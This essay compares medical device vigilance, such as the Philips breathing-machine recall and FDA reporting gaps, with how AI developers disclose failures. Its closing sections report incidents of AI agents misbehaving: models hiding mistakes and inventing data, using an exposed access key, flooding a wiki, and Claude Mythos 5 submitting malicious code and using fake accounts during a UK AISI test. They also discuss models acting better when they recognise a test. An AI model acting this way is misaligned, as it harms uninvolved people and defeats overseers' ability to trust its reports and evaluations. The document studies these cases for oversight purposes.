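The most serious recent failure involved breathing machines made by Philips Respironics, a US subsidiary of the Dutch company Philips. They included ventilators and CPAP machines, which use air pressure to hold the airway open in people with sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. The company put polyurethane foam in the machines to make them quieter, but the foam could crumble in heat and humidity, and users could then inhale the particles.

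ProPublica and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette reconstructed what happened from company records, FDA data and more than 200 interviews. In June 2010 Philips found foam particles in a machine that a customer had returned. By the end of 2014 it had received more than 500 complaints, many describing black particles or dust. In 2015 it learned that foam was breaking down in ventilators in Japan. Those machines were repaired, but Philips kept using the foam everywhere else. In 2018 one of its engineers told the foam supplier by email that the material was shedding into the air path. Philips did not open a formal investigation until 2019.

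Over 11 years, Philips Respironics withheld more than 3,700 complaints about its breathing machines from the FDA. In April 2021 it told the FDA that it planned a correction, and in June it announced a recall that affected 15 million machines worldwide. The FDA classified the recall as Class I.

Philips said it had evaluated the complaints case by case and decided it did not need to report them. It said it recognised the potential significance of the problem only in early 2021, and later handed over the complaints out of caution. FDA told the reporters that the company should have submitted many complaints it held. RAPS's *FDA inspection turns up more problems for Philips Respironics* reports that the foam had been tested as early as 2016, and that senior managers had known of possible foam problems since at least January 2020.

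Case-by-case evaluation may have been part of the problem. A little dust in one machine looks like a cleaning issue, and an employee can reasonably conclude that it will not seriously hurt anyone. A company can reach that conclusion hundreds of times without anyone asking why so many customers are finding dust.

FDA also missed warnings it did receive. FDA's *Problems Reported with Recalled Philips Ventilators, BiPAP Machines, and CPAP Machines* counts only 30 reports between 2011 and April 2021 that Philips had linked to the foam, none of which mentioned an injury or death. But ProPublica found in a companion investigation that Philips had sent hundreds of other complaints about the machines over the same decade. Scores of them mentioned contamination, and none led FDA to alert doctors or patients.

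The correction also went badly. When FDA inspected a Philips factory between August and November 2021, its investigator found no documented investigation or risk analysis to support the company's choice of which foam-containing products to recall. In March 2022 FDA ordered Philips to notify users because its earlier efforts had been inadequate. Later that year, Philips reported that the replacement foam in some repaired ventilators could come loose and block the air inlet. In April 2024, almost 14 years after the customer returned the first machine, a federal court approved a settlement that restricted the company's production and sale of new machines and required it to carry out a plan to help patients.

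How much harm the foam did is still disputed. By the end of September 2023, FDA had received 561 reports linking deaths to it. Philips replied, in a statement that Medical Design Development published, that 93% of the roughly 99,000 reports it had filed by the end of 2022 alleged malfunctions without serious injury. The company also concluded from its own tests that the foam was unlikely to cause appreciable harm, but FDA judged those tests inadequate and asked for more. Vigilance failed whether or not the foam made anyone ill, because for a decade users breathed through machines whose maker had evidence of a possible danger and did not warn them.

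### Why report counts cannot give rates

FDA received 30 reports about the foam in Philips breathing machines in the decade before April 2021 and more than 116,000 in the following two and a half years. Worsening foam alone cannot explain an increase that large. Philips reviewed its old files, and patients who heard about the recall checked inside their machines and sent in reports.

The number of reports is roughly the number of people who use a device, multiplied by the share of users it harms, multiplied by the share of those cases that someone reports. Suppose a million people use a glucose meter and FDA receives 300 reports of harm in a year. If people report half of all cases, the meter harms 0.06% of its users. If they report 0.5%, it harms 6%. MAUDE contains neither the number of users nor the share of cases reported, so its data can't show which rate is correct.

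Comparing two products has the same problem. The one with more reports may be more dangerous, more popular or made by a company that is more conscientious about reporting. The FDA warns that reports alone usually cannot establish how common a problem is or what caused it. Reports can still point to a possible problem to test with other data.

The planned studies that FDA can order under section 522 could supply such data, because researchers know how many patients they are following. But even a maker that meets every deadline may need more than four years from the order to produce an answer, and by then it may be selling a different model.

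### Software

Stand-alone medical software accounts for very few reports. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* counts 215 reports from 2015 to 2019 under product codes for such software, compared with 5.1 million for all devices. The count excludes software inside other equipment, such as the program that controls an infusion pump. Either stand-alone software was remarkably safe or people seldom reported its faults.

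FDA had authorised 950 medical devices that use artificial intelligence by August 2024. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) compiled a final dataset of 823 such devices that the agency cleared between 2010 and 2023. They could link only 943 reports to these devices.

Two products accounted for 63% of the reports. One identifies microbes in laboratory samples and had 319 reports, mostly about misidentified organisms. The other is a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app and had 275, many about wrong readings. Babic and colleagues also write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. That seems inconsistent with their own table, in which the four largest product categories account for only 82%.

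Babic and colleagues suggest that the makers of these two products may have been more diligent about reporting, so the products were not necessarily the worst. A remote heart monitor had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send an emergency alert.

The reports also lacked detail. None gave the location of the event, 73% did not show whether the reporter was a health professional (compared with 43% for devices in general), and 32% had no date (compared with 22%). These gaps matter more for AI because a program that works well in one hospital may perform poorly in another with different patients.

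Reporters classified 91% of the events as malfunctions and only two as deaths. Both people who died used the glucose monitor, and neither family blamed the device. In another report, a heart-scan analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The maker found that an analyst, not the software, had made the mistake. Babic and colleagues consider "injury" the wrong category for this event, but US law counts user error, so the maker may have been right to report it. The more serious problem is that the category does not show whether the AI failed.

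Some faults in AI devices do not fit the form. Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that tells each of 100 patients they have an 80% chance of a disease, when only 30 have it. If the program were accurate, about 80 would. But none of the 70 healthy patients can point to an error, because an 80% chance of disease leaves a 20% chance of being well. The fault appears only when someone compares many predictions with the patients' outcomes.

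A program's accuracy can also fall without any change to its code. Its patients may begin to differ from the people whose data trained it (*covariate shift*), or the relationship between symptoms and disease may change (*concept drift*). For example, a program trained on one population may underestimate risk in another where the same test result more often means serious illness. Each doctor would see an occasional wrong answer, which is normal for a diagnostic tool, and would have no reason to report a malfunction. If the program became useless, doctors might stop looking at it without reporting that either.

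Recalls suggest that makers and regulators find some faults by means other than adverse event reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers devices cleared from 1995 to July 2023. Of these, 5.2% had at least one reported adverse event and 5.8% had been recalled.

### Warnings and recalls that worked

Reports have also led to timely action. In 2022 FDA staff noticed reports that a silicone breathing tube could block a patient's airway. A single hospital might not have seen enough cases to recognise the pattern. FDA warned health care providers by letter, and two days later the maker sent its customers a safety notice explaining what to do if the tube became blocked. FDA classified the recall as Class I that September.

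In July 2024, the maker told customers to stop using the tubes altogether, after 77 complaints since March 2020 of problems ranging from poor ventilation to brain injury and death. The first warning came quickly once FDA had spotted the pattern, but the tubes stayed in use for about two more years.

Makers also correct many products without an order. GAO counted 3,934 device recalls in the US from October 2019 to September 2024, including 350 in Class I. Makers identified the problem themselves in 96% of them, and FDA did not have to mandate any. FDA has mandated only four device recalls since it gained that power in 1990, most recently in 1992. These figures do not show how many of the recalls began with an incident report, or how long the makers had known about the problems.

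Makers' investigations are often adequate as well. *Quality analysis of manufacturer's incident reports regarding medical devices* rates 58% of makers' final reports as excellent and 16% as unacceptable. Makers closed most cases within two months. But they answered the question about similar incidents with the same root cause in only 56% of reports. Regulators need that answer to tell an isolated fault from a pattern.

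FDA has limited capacity to check all this work. Its officials told GAO that they receive and review between two and four million adverse event reports a year. They also said that, because they lack staff, they often skip in-person checks on recalls and do not always read makers' progress reports. FDA tries to close a recall within three months of the maker's declaring it complete, but missed that target in 74% of the cases GAO examined. It planned to add four people to its recall team, but a 2025 federal hiring freeze kept it from filling three of the posts, and the contract for the fourth was cancelled.

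Nobody knows how many injuries vigilance has prevented. If the 2022 letter led an anaesthetist to choose a different breathing tube, the operation went normally and there was nothing to record. Counts of reports and recalls are ambiguous too. More reports may mean worse devices or more honest makers, and more recalls may mean that makers are building more faulty products or catching more of the faults. A proper test would compare similar devices under different reporting rules and measure harm from patients' medical records. Without one, both sides rely on examples. Supporters of vigilance can point to the breathing tube, and critics to Philips, where the system existed but the company and the regulator did not make it work.

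### Ten weaknesses

1. *Late reports:* makers miss the legal deadline, sometimes by more than six months.
2. *Misclassified events:* a reporter puts a death or injury in a category that gets less attention.
3. *Under-reporting:* people who see harm do not report it, or do not know how.
4. *Hidden reports:* the regulator has information that doctors, patients and researchers cannot see.
5. *Withheld complaints:* a maker judges complaints one at a time, decides that none is reportable and overlooks the pattern.
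6. *Missing denominators:* nobody can turn a count of reports into a rate of harm.
7. *Incomplete reports:* missing dates, places and other details prevent a proper investigation.
8. *Slow studies:* the answer arrives years after the question, when the product may have changed.
9. *Faults visible only in aggregate:* accuracy falls across many users, but no single case looks like a malfunction.
10. *Thin oversight:* the regulator has too few staff to follow up reports and check that corrections worked.

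## Does device law already cover general-purpose chatbots?

Device law covers a chatbot only if its maker intends people to use it for a medical purpose. A company can therefore offer a chatbot that routinely answers questions about chest pain and antidepressants without becoming a device maker, as long as it disclaims medical use and regulators accept the disclaimer. In the US, commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the FDA's purview, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive.

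### The intended-purpose test

US law defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article meant for diagnosing a disease or other condition, or for treating, curing or preventing disease. Whether software meets this definition can depend on how a company sells it. Suppose two companies build chatbots on the same language model, and one advertises help with anything while the other advertises a way to find out whether a mole is cancerous. Only the second company has clearly sold a device, even if both chatbots give the same answer about the same mole.

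The developer of the model does not become a device maker just because the second company built on it. FDA noted in a briefing document on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) that a device may query models that are not themselves devices. FDA also looks at each function of a product separately, so a symptom checker inside a general-purpose chatbot could be a device even if its homework help is not.

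The EU test depends more on what the maker says about the product. Under the EU regulation, a product's intended purpose is the use its maker states on the label, in the instructions, in promotional material and in the clinical evaluation. The preamble adds that general-purpose software is not a device, even when people use it in a healthcare setting. The EU's Court of Justice ruled similarly under older rules in *Brain Products v BioSemi* (2012), which concerned a system that recorded electrical activity in the brain. The court held that a product for investigating a bodily process is a device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose.

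The UK regulator, the MHRA, applied the test to language models in a March 2023 blog post. It wrote that a general-purpose model is unlikely to be a device if its developer makes no medical claims, but that a model a company develops or adapts for medical purposes probably is one.

### Evidence beyond the label

In the US, a disclaimer alone does not determine whether a chatbot is a medical device, because FDA looks at the maker's *objective intent*. This means what an outsider would conclude from the company's words and conduct, including its advertising, its employees' statements, the product's design and distribution, and the company's knowledge of how customers actually use it.

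For a chatbot, such evidence might include an advertisement in which a man describes his rash, or a button that imports blood-test results. An internal memo on how many users ask about symptoms would also be relevant, but weaker, because a company can know about a use without wanting it.

Federal regulations bar FDA from inferring a new intended use for an authorised device solely from the maker's knowledge that health professionals use it in an unapproved way. That protection would not help the operator of a chatbot that FDA has never authorised. The EU definition does not list known use, so it is harder to argue there that a chatbot is a device because of how people use it.

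### What FDA's guidance covers

Two nonbinding guidance documents from January 2026 come closest to answering the question, although neither was written for general-purpose chatbots. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) says the agency does not intend to check whether low-risk wellness products are devices. If they are, it does not intend to enforce the device rules, including the duty to report adverse events under Part 803, against them.

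To qualify, a product must have only wellness uses and pose little risk. An app that claims to help people relax qualifies, but one that claims to treat an anxiety disorder does not. An app that tracks sleep and exercise can mention anxiety and still qualify if it claims only that a healthy routine may help people live well with anxiety.

A product loses this protection if its labelling, advertising, interface or functionality includes treatment guidance or references to specific diseases. The word "functionality" could matter for chatbots, because a chatbot advertised for relaxation is giving treatment guidance if it tells a user how to taper off an antidepressant. FDA placed this list in a passage about products that measure the body, such as wristbands that estimate blood pressure, so it is unclear how far the list applies to conversation. The guidance's examples of risk involve lasers,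 implants and needles, and none involves harm from persuasion.

Losing the protection does not by itself make a chatbot a device, because FDA would still have to show a medical purpose. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) seems to make that easier. In 2016 Congress narrowed the definition of a device to exclude some software that advises health professionals, if they can review the basis for each recommendation and do not rely mainly on the software. But FDA writes that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers still meets the definition, and gives the example of a program that calculates an insulin dose for a person with diabetes.

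Read literally, that covers a chatbot that tells a father how much ibuprofen to give his daughter. But the guidance concerns functions that a maker intends for medical decisions, so coverage still depends on intent. FDA also says it will follow its existing policies for patient software, under which it leaves some low-risk devices alone. Marty Makary, then FDA's commissioner, presented the revised guidance as a way to cut unnecessary regulation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds no fundamental shift.

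### The 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. The agency says on its web page for the paper that the paper is not guidance and changes no policy, and it leaves open whether it already has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

FDA did not say which generative AI functions count as devices (Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away. Patients, health care providers and companies had submitted hundreds of comments by early November (Reuter, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, 2026).

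For software that is a device, FDA suggests judging risk by what the software does and how serious a wrong answer would be. According to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, advice on treating poison ivy with hydrocortisone would rank low, and advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care would rank high. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes FDA's observation that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an answer less directive. A conversation can also begin with general information and drift into instructions. If FDA applied the same reasoning when deciding what counts as a device, standard disclaimers would protect chatbot companies less.

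FDA has little experience with generative AI products. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that uses generative AI. Innolitics, however, reports that FDA cleared a product with a language-model function from the company UpDoc in December 2025. The two sources may define generative AI devices differently, since Innolitics describes UpDoc's product as a conversational layer around a fixed medical protocol.

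### What FDA's advisers suggested

FDA has twice asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about generative AI. At the first meeting, in November 2024, members discussed how to monitor devices that use it after sale. They suggested that companies periodically review chat transcripts, that users report errors to the manufacturer, and that a central database sort those errors by severity (Craven, 2024, *Generative AI*).

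Members also discussed what such a system should look for. The physician Chevon Rariy suggested that FDA might define reportable errors broadly instead of listing them. Jessica Jackson, a psychologist, wanted monitoring to distinguish product failures from bad setup. Diana Miller of the device maker Medtronic warned against adding requirements that conflict with existing ones. The committee was discussing medical devices, so its suggestions would not apply to ChatGPT unless FDA treated it as one.

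The second meeting, in November 2025, was about digital mental health devices, but speakers also raised concerns about people who turn to unregulated chatbots for support. William Agnew, an AI ethics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the meeting that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists, according to MedTech Dive. The publication also cites a study in which nearly a quarter of language-model users reported using one for mental health.

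Agnew and five colleagues then answered an FDA request for comment on measuring how AI devices perform in real use. Stanford HAI's *Response to FDA's Request for Comment on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) recommends that companies be required to report their performance evaluations and safety protocols, and that a trusted third party evaluate mental health chatbots. Those reports would describe tests and precautions, so a duty to report cases where people were harmed would be a separate requirement.

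They also want companies to designate which of their products are designed for therapy. That would make it harder to sell a therapy chatbot while staying vague about its purpose, but it might not cover a general-purpose chatbot that people use as a therapist.

### The case that ChatGPT Health is a device

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Users can upload their health records, and OpenAI promises to help them understand test results, prepare for appointments and explore wellness strategies. It also states that the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment."

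Quincy Martin, a student fellow at Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, and Alex Peile, a Harvard law student, argue in the center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (May 2026) that this disclaimer fails. They start from the rule that one medical function is enough to bring a product under FDA's authority, even if its other functions only support a healthy lifestyle. They then look beyond the disclaimer for evidence of intent. They argue that people will predictably use ChatGPT Health to avoid the cost of seeing a doctor about a cough or a blemish, and note that OpenAI has acknowledged that users routinely ask ChatGPT about health. If OpenAI has not built the product to prevent diagnosis, they treat the omission as a deliberate design choice, and therefore as evidence of intended use.

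The last step is the weakest. If failing to prevent a use proved intent, search engines and medical textbooks could also be devices, since neither stops people from diagnosing themselves. The argument is stronger if it rests on what OpenAI added. A company that asks for a user's medical records and offers to explain her test results does more than tolerate health questions. FDA's statement that software giving recommendations to patients is a device also supports the conclusion, at least for answers that tell the user what to do as well as explain.

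### The strongest reply

OpenAI could reply that explaining a cholesterol result is different from diagnosing heart disease. Patients have long looked up such results in books and on websites, and a chatbot that explains the numbers and suggests questions for a doctor does much the same job. On this view, the disclaimer accurately describes the product, and a user who asks for a diagnosis anyway is misusing it. The reply is persuasive only if the chatbot usually behaves as the disclaimer describes. If the chatbot regularly names a disease and recommends a drug, OpenAI would have trouble arguing that it intended only to inform.

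A developer could also argue that the US Constitution protects its chatbot's answers as speech, just as it protects the publication of medical information. In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of a drug salesman who had promoted a medicine for unapproved uses, because the government had prosecuted him for his speech. It is uncertain whether that protection extends to chatbots. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing *Garcia v. Character Technologies* said she was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. The argument also seems weaker for a personalised insulin dose, which looks more like a service than a publication.

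The practical objection is that device status would bring far more than a duty to report harm. Depending on its risk class, a device may need FDA's authorisation before sale, and later changes may need another review. Makers can describe some changes in advance and have FDA agree to them, but Hall Render notes that changes to generative AI are hard to specify beforehand. A developer that replaces its model every few months might block health questions to avoid these requirements. That would prevent some dangerous answers, but it would also turn away someone without a doctor who needs to know that her symptoms are an emergency.

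The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, argues in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that the term "device" should not extend to software outside the legal definition, and that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. It supports FDA's idea of judging risk by what a function does and how harmful an error would be.

Martin and Peile have a plausible case that some functions of ChatGPT Health are devices. Their case is much weaker for ordinary ChatGPT, which OpenAI offers for no single purpose. No court has settled either question.

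### What follows from each answer

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about pain in her calf after a long flight. It tells her she has strained a muscle, and two days later she dies of a blood clot. If the chatbot is a device and FDA enforces the rules, its maker has 30 days from learning of the death to report it, and must investigate and correct any fault. If the chatbot is not a device, its maker has no duty under device law to tell anyone. The practical result is the same if the chatbot meets the legal definition of a device but FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules.

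Device status would also require companies to report many events that hurt nobody, because the duty to report extends to dangerous malfunctions. Suppose 1% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users each asked one health question a week, and one answer in 1,000 was dangerous enough to be reportable. If OpenAI detected them all, it would have to file about 8,000 reports a week, or 416,000 a year, unless FDA let it combine them. FDA already receives two to four million device reports each year.

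Many harms would still fall outside the system because device law depends on medical purpose, and these harms can grow out of any conversation. Adam Raine, for example, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork. If FDA classified only a chatbot's health functions as a device, a user who came to believe that the chatbot was divine might never have used them.

This helps explain why many proposals adopt only the vigilance duties from device law. Approval before sale requires evidence that a product is safe and effective for a stated use, and a general-purpose chatbot has no stated use. Reporting and investigation start from an event, so lawmakers could require them without first deciding whether a chatbot is a medical device.

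FDA is considering a milder version of this shift for generative AI devices. It has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, such as repeated tests and clinicians' reviews of sampled answers. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, writes that FDA has been reluctant to do this for other devices, and that its ideas for monitoring after sale may require new legal powers.

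Lawmakers who borrow only the vigilance duties would still have to replace the intended-purpose test, because device law also uses it to define a malfunction. A glucose meter that shows 180 when the true level is 90 has failed to perform as intended. If a chatbot agrees with a frightened man that his neighbours are spying on him, investigators can call that a malfunction only if someone has first specified how the chatbot should have answered.

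## What do AI developers disclose voluntarily when something goes wrong?

AI developers disclose a good deal about failures they find in testing and training, but much less about harm to users. As long as device law does not apply to their chatbots, they can largely choose what to publish. US law has no broad requirement to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm, as Merken and Scarcella explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026).

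### What the companies publish

Developers usually publish a *system card* or *model card* with a new model, which describes how they tested the model and what they found. The card comes out at release, so it cannot cover what happens once the public starts using the model.

The developer also chooses what to measure. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43% of one set of test transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (LessWrong user cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. If the model behaved better because it recognised the test, the card makes it look safer than it is.

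OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also publish reports on people who misuse their models for hacking, fraud or propaganda, and Meta reports on influence campaigns that it removes from its social networks. These reports focus on wrongdoing by users, so they contain little about users whom a chatbot has harmed.

Users can complain through a feedback button or a form. At OpenAI, such feedback can start an investigation, as can an automated alert or an employee's concern, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Unlike most reports to FDA, however, a click on the thumbs-down button does not create a public record.

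Some companies also publish a *post-mortem*, an account of what went wrong and what they changed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during internal use in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. A device maker's corrective and preventive action follows much the same steps. OpenAI had also published a post-mortem in 2025 after withdrawing an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o from public use.

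*Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives a rough idea of how companies differ in what they disclose about agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. It used a language model to search public documents for cases of agents misbehaving, and included every case with enough detail. Of the 24 cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, three came from an OpenAI blog post, and none came from Google or Meta. These counts don't show that Anthropic's models are the worst, because Anthropic may just disclose more. Meta also has less to disclose in one respect, because it released its Llama models for anyone to download and cannot see the conversations people have with their own copies.

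### OpenAI's reporting policy

In September 2026, OpenAI published a policy on reporting misbehaviour after outsiders exposed a case it had not disclosed. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the episode the next day and promised a reporting framework. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) cites a Reuters report that company officials had known about the posts for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face.

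OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* followed on 16 September. *Misalignment* here means a model fails to follow human values and safety goals. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the procedure. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which generally involve other organisations, take longer. Employees who want to disclose a case can appeal to senior leadership if colleagues overrule them.

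Six business days is much shorter than the FDA's usual 30 calendar days, but the FDA's deadline is legally binding and runs from the day any employee of the manufacturer learns of an event. OpenAI chooses the track itself, and security or legal obligations can delay publication further.

OpenAI published six cases along with the policy. In one, a model in training wrote itself instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data. In another, a model looking for company earnings found and used someone's exposed access key, and made up the figures when it still couldn't find them. Fried and Sabin date the earliest case to October 2025, 11 months before OpenAI published it. OpenAI says it observed all six in the previous six months, so it may have taken months to notice the earliest one.

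The six incidents OpenAI disclosed all came from unreleased models or training runs (Constantin, *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, 2026). It is unclear how OpenAI's disclosure policy would apply to a user who comes to harm. Suppose ChatGPT tells a man that his chest pain is heartburn, and he dies of a heart attack. The test under device law would be whether the product may have contributed to his death, but under the policy OpenAI's staff would first have to decide whether the answer was misalignment or an ordinary mistake.

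Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company hoped its framework would inform shared standards and regulation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure has limits and that expanding existing laws would be a more durable solution. The wiki episode supports Johnston's view, since OpenAI had weeks to disclose it but did so only after others had.

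### How many ChatGPT users appear to be in distress

OpenAI's most important disclosure about ordinary users is its estimate of how many show possible psychosis or mania (0.07%) and suicidal planning or intent (0.15%) each week, published on 27 October 2025 in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. The company also estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The Decoder converts each 0.15% figure to about 1.2 million people. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

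To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to how each problem appears in conversation and had outside clinicians review its definitions. It then used a detection system to flag real conversations that seemed to match. The figures therefore describe what people typed and are not diagnoses.

OpenAI acknowledges that its system produces false alarms, which can greatly distort estimates of a rare problem. If 500 out of a million users show signs of psychosis, the true share is 0.05%. A system that catches 400 of them but wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else, or about 500 people, would put the share at 0.09%, and more than half of its flags would be false alarms. A system that catches only 250 and flags nobody else would put it at 0.025%. OpenAI published neither its false-alarm rate nor the share of real cases it misses, so outsiders cannot tell whether its estimate of 0.07% is too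 high or too low.

The weekly shares do not give a yearly total either. If 1.2 million people had suicidal conversations each week, the number of people over a year could range from 1.2 million, if they were the same people every week, to about 62 million, if they were different people each week.

The most serious omission is how often ChatGPT replied badly to these users. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced replies that broke its guidelines on suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it did not give the rate before or after. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%. If 3.5% of the 1.2 million people received a bad reply in a week, that would be 42,000 people, compared with 420 at 0.035%.

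OpenAI reported that its updated model met the company's guidelines in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use.

Clinicians also compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o and found 52% fewer undesirable replies about suicide and self-harm. The article *ChatGPT*, from the German technology publisher heise, questions why OpenAI used a different model for this comparison. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across the subjects they reviewed, so even with a perfect log, reviewers would disagree about many replies.

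OpenAI also did not break the estimates down by age or report what happened to those people afterwards. Without that information, nobody can tell how many were children, how many were ill before they used ChatGPT, or how many it helped.

The estimates do not show a trend. OpenAI warned that future measurements might not be comparable, and Au Yeung and colleagues were still relying on the October 2025 figures in August 2026. OpenAI promised to test how future models handle emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide, but those tests measure how a model replies, not how many people are in distress.

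Despite these gaps, the estimates include people who never complained, and a device maker that only waits for complaints would not know about them.

### Two investigations of the same incident

Two detailed accounts from October 2026 show what an outside body and a developer can each learn from the same failure. Both concern a test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems on 28 July 2026.

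In some runs, the model acted on the real internet against people who had nothing to do with the exercise. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The project did not accept the code and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, which makes this a near miss in device vigilance terms.

AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, a week after noticing it. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that AISI had reviewed 122 runs with several models and found unsanctioned actions in 10. Mythos 5 attempted 43 runs and accounted for nine of those 10, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty."

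Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated characters, so the attack may have been an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, AISI's technical account. They went back to the point just before the attack and edited the summary the model used to keep track of its work, adding as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with simulated responses instead of the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

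After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when the researchers let it continue, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. When they added an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked, even though they answered that an attack would cause harm. An honest mistake therefore does not explain the behaviour well.

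The experiment also shows that investigators can sometimes examine a model almost as an engineer examines a faulty pump, provided they have the full record and access to the same model. They have to repeat the test many times because the replies vary.

AISI suspected that Anthropic's safety training had carried over poorly from direct questions to long tasks, but it would have needed detailed information about the training to check. Anthropic, which also investigated, has that information, but it has a stake in the findings because it sells the model.

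AISI acknowledged that it had partly enabled the behaviour by deliberately allowing internet access and switching off safety filters. According to Cyber Daily, it had also misconfigured the tasks so that they had no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. The two organisations shared their findings and agreed that a small number of researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent evaluation group, for a separate review.

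AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues think recognising the test may partly explain the improvement in Claude Opus 5.5. A device maker's corrective action is not complete until someone has checked that it worked. If newer models behave well only when they suspect a test, the problem may remain in ordinary use.

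AISI depends on developers' cooperation for this kind of work. Jones reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (September 2026) that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI for testing, the first time the company had bypassed the institute. AISI included the model in its October investigation, so it still had some access.

### What developers can find in their logs

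A developer that keeps conversation logs can search them for events that nobody reported. Device makers seldom have such detailed records of use. Philips, for example, first saw its crumbling foam in a machine that a customer had returned.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that searching past transcripts can uncover incidents but can also miss them. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests for cases in which Claude had reached the real internet. It found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and disclosed them on 30 July 2026. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff discovered that the search had missed some tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident from January.

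Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) that were flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. No device maker could re-examine its product's past behaviour on that scale. But an earlier search had failed because Anthropic looked in too few places, and it noticed only because it was preparing the records for an outsider.

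Those transcripts came largely from tests and training. OpenAI also searches conversations with the public, if users' settings allow it. It uses language models to find conversations in which the user's mood worsens, assess whether ChatGPT caused this, and group the results by theme. This active surveillance could reveal a pattern that no single user would recognise, but it could miss a user whose mood improves when ChatGPT agrees that he is a prophet. OpenAI also can't tell from its logs whether a user later went to hospital, unless the user mentions it in a later conversation.

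### Collections based on news reports

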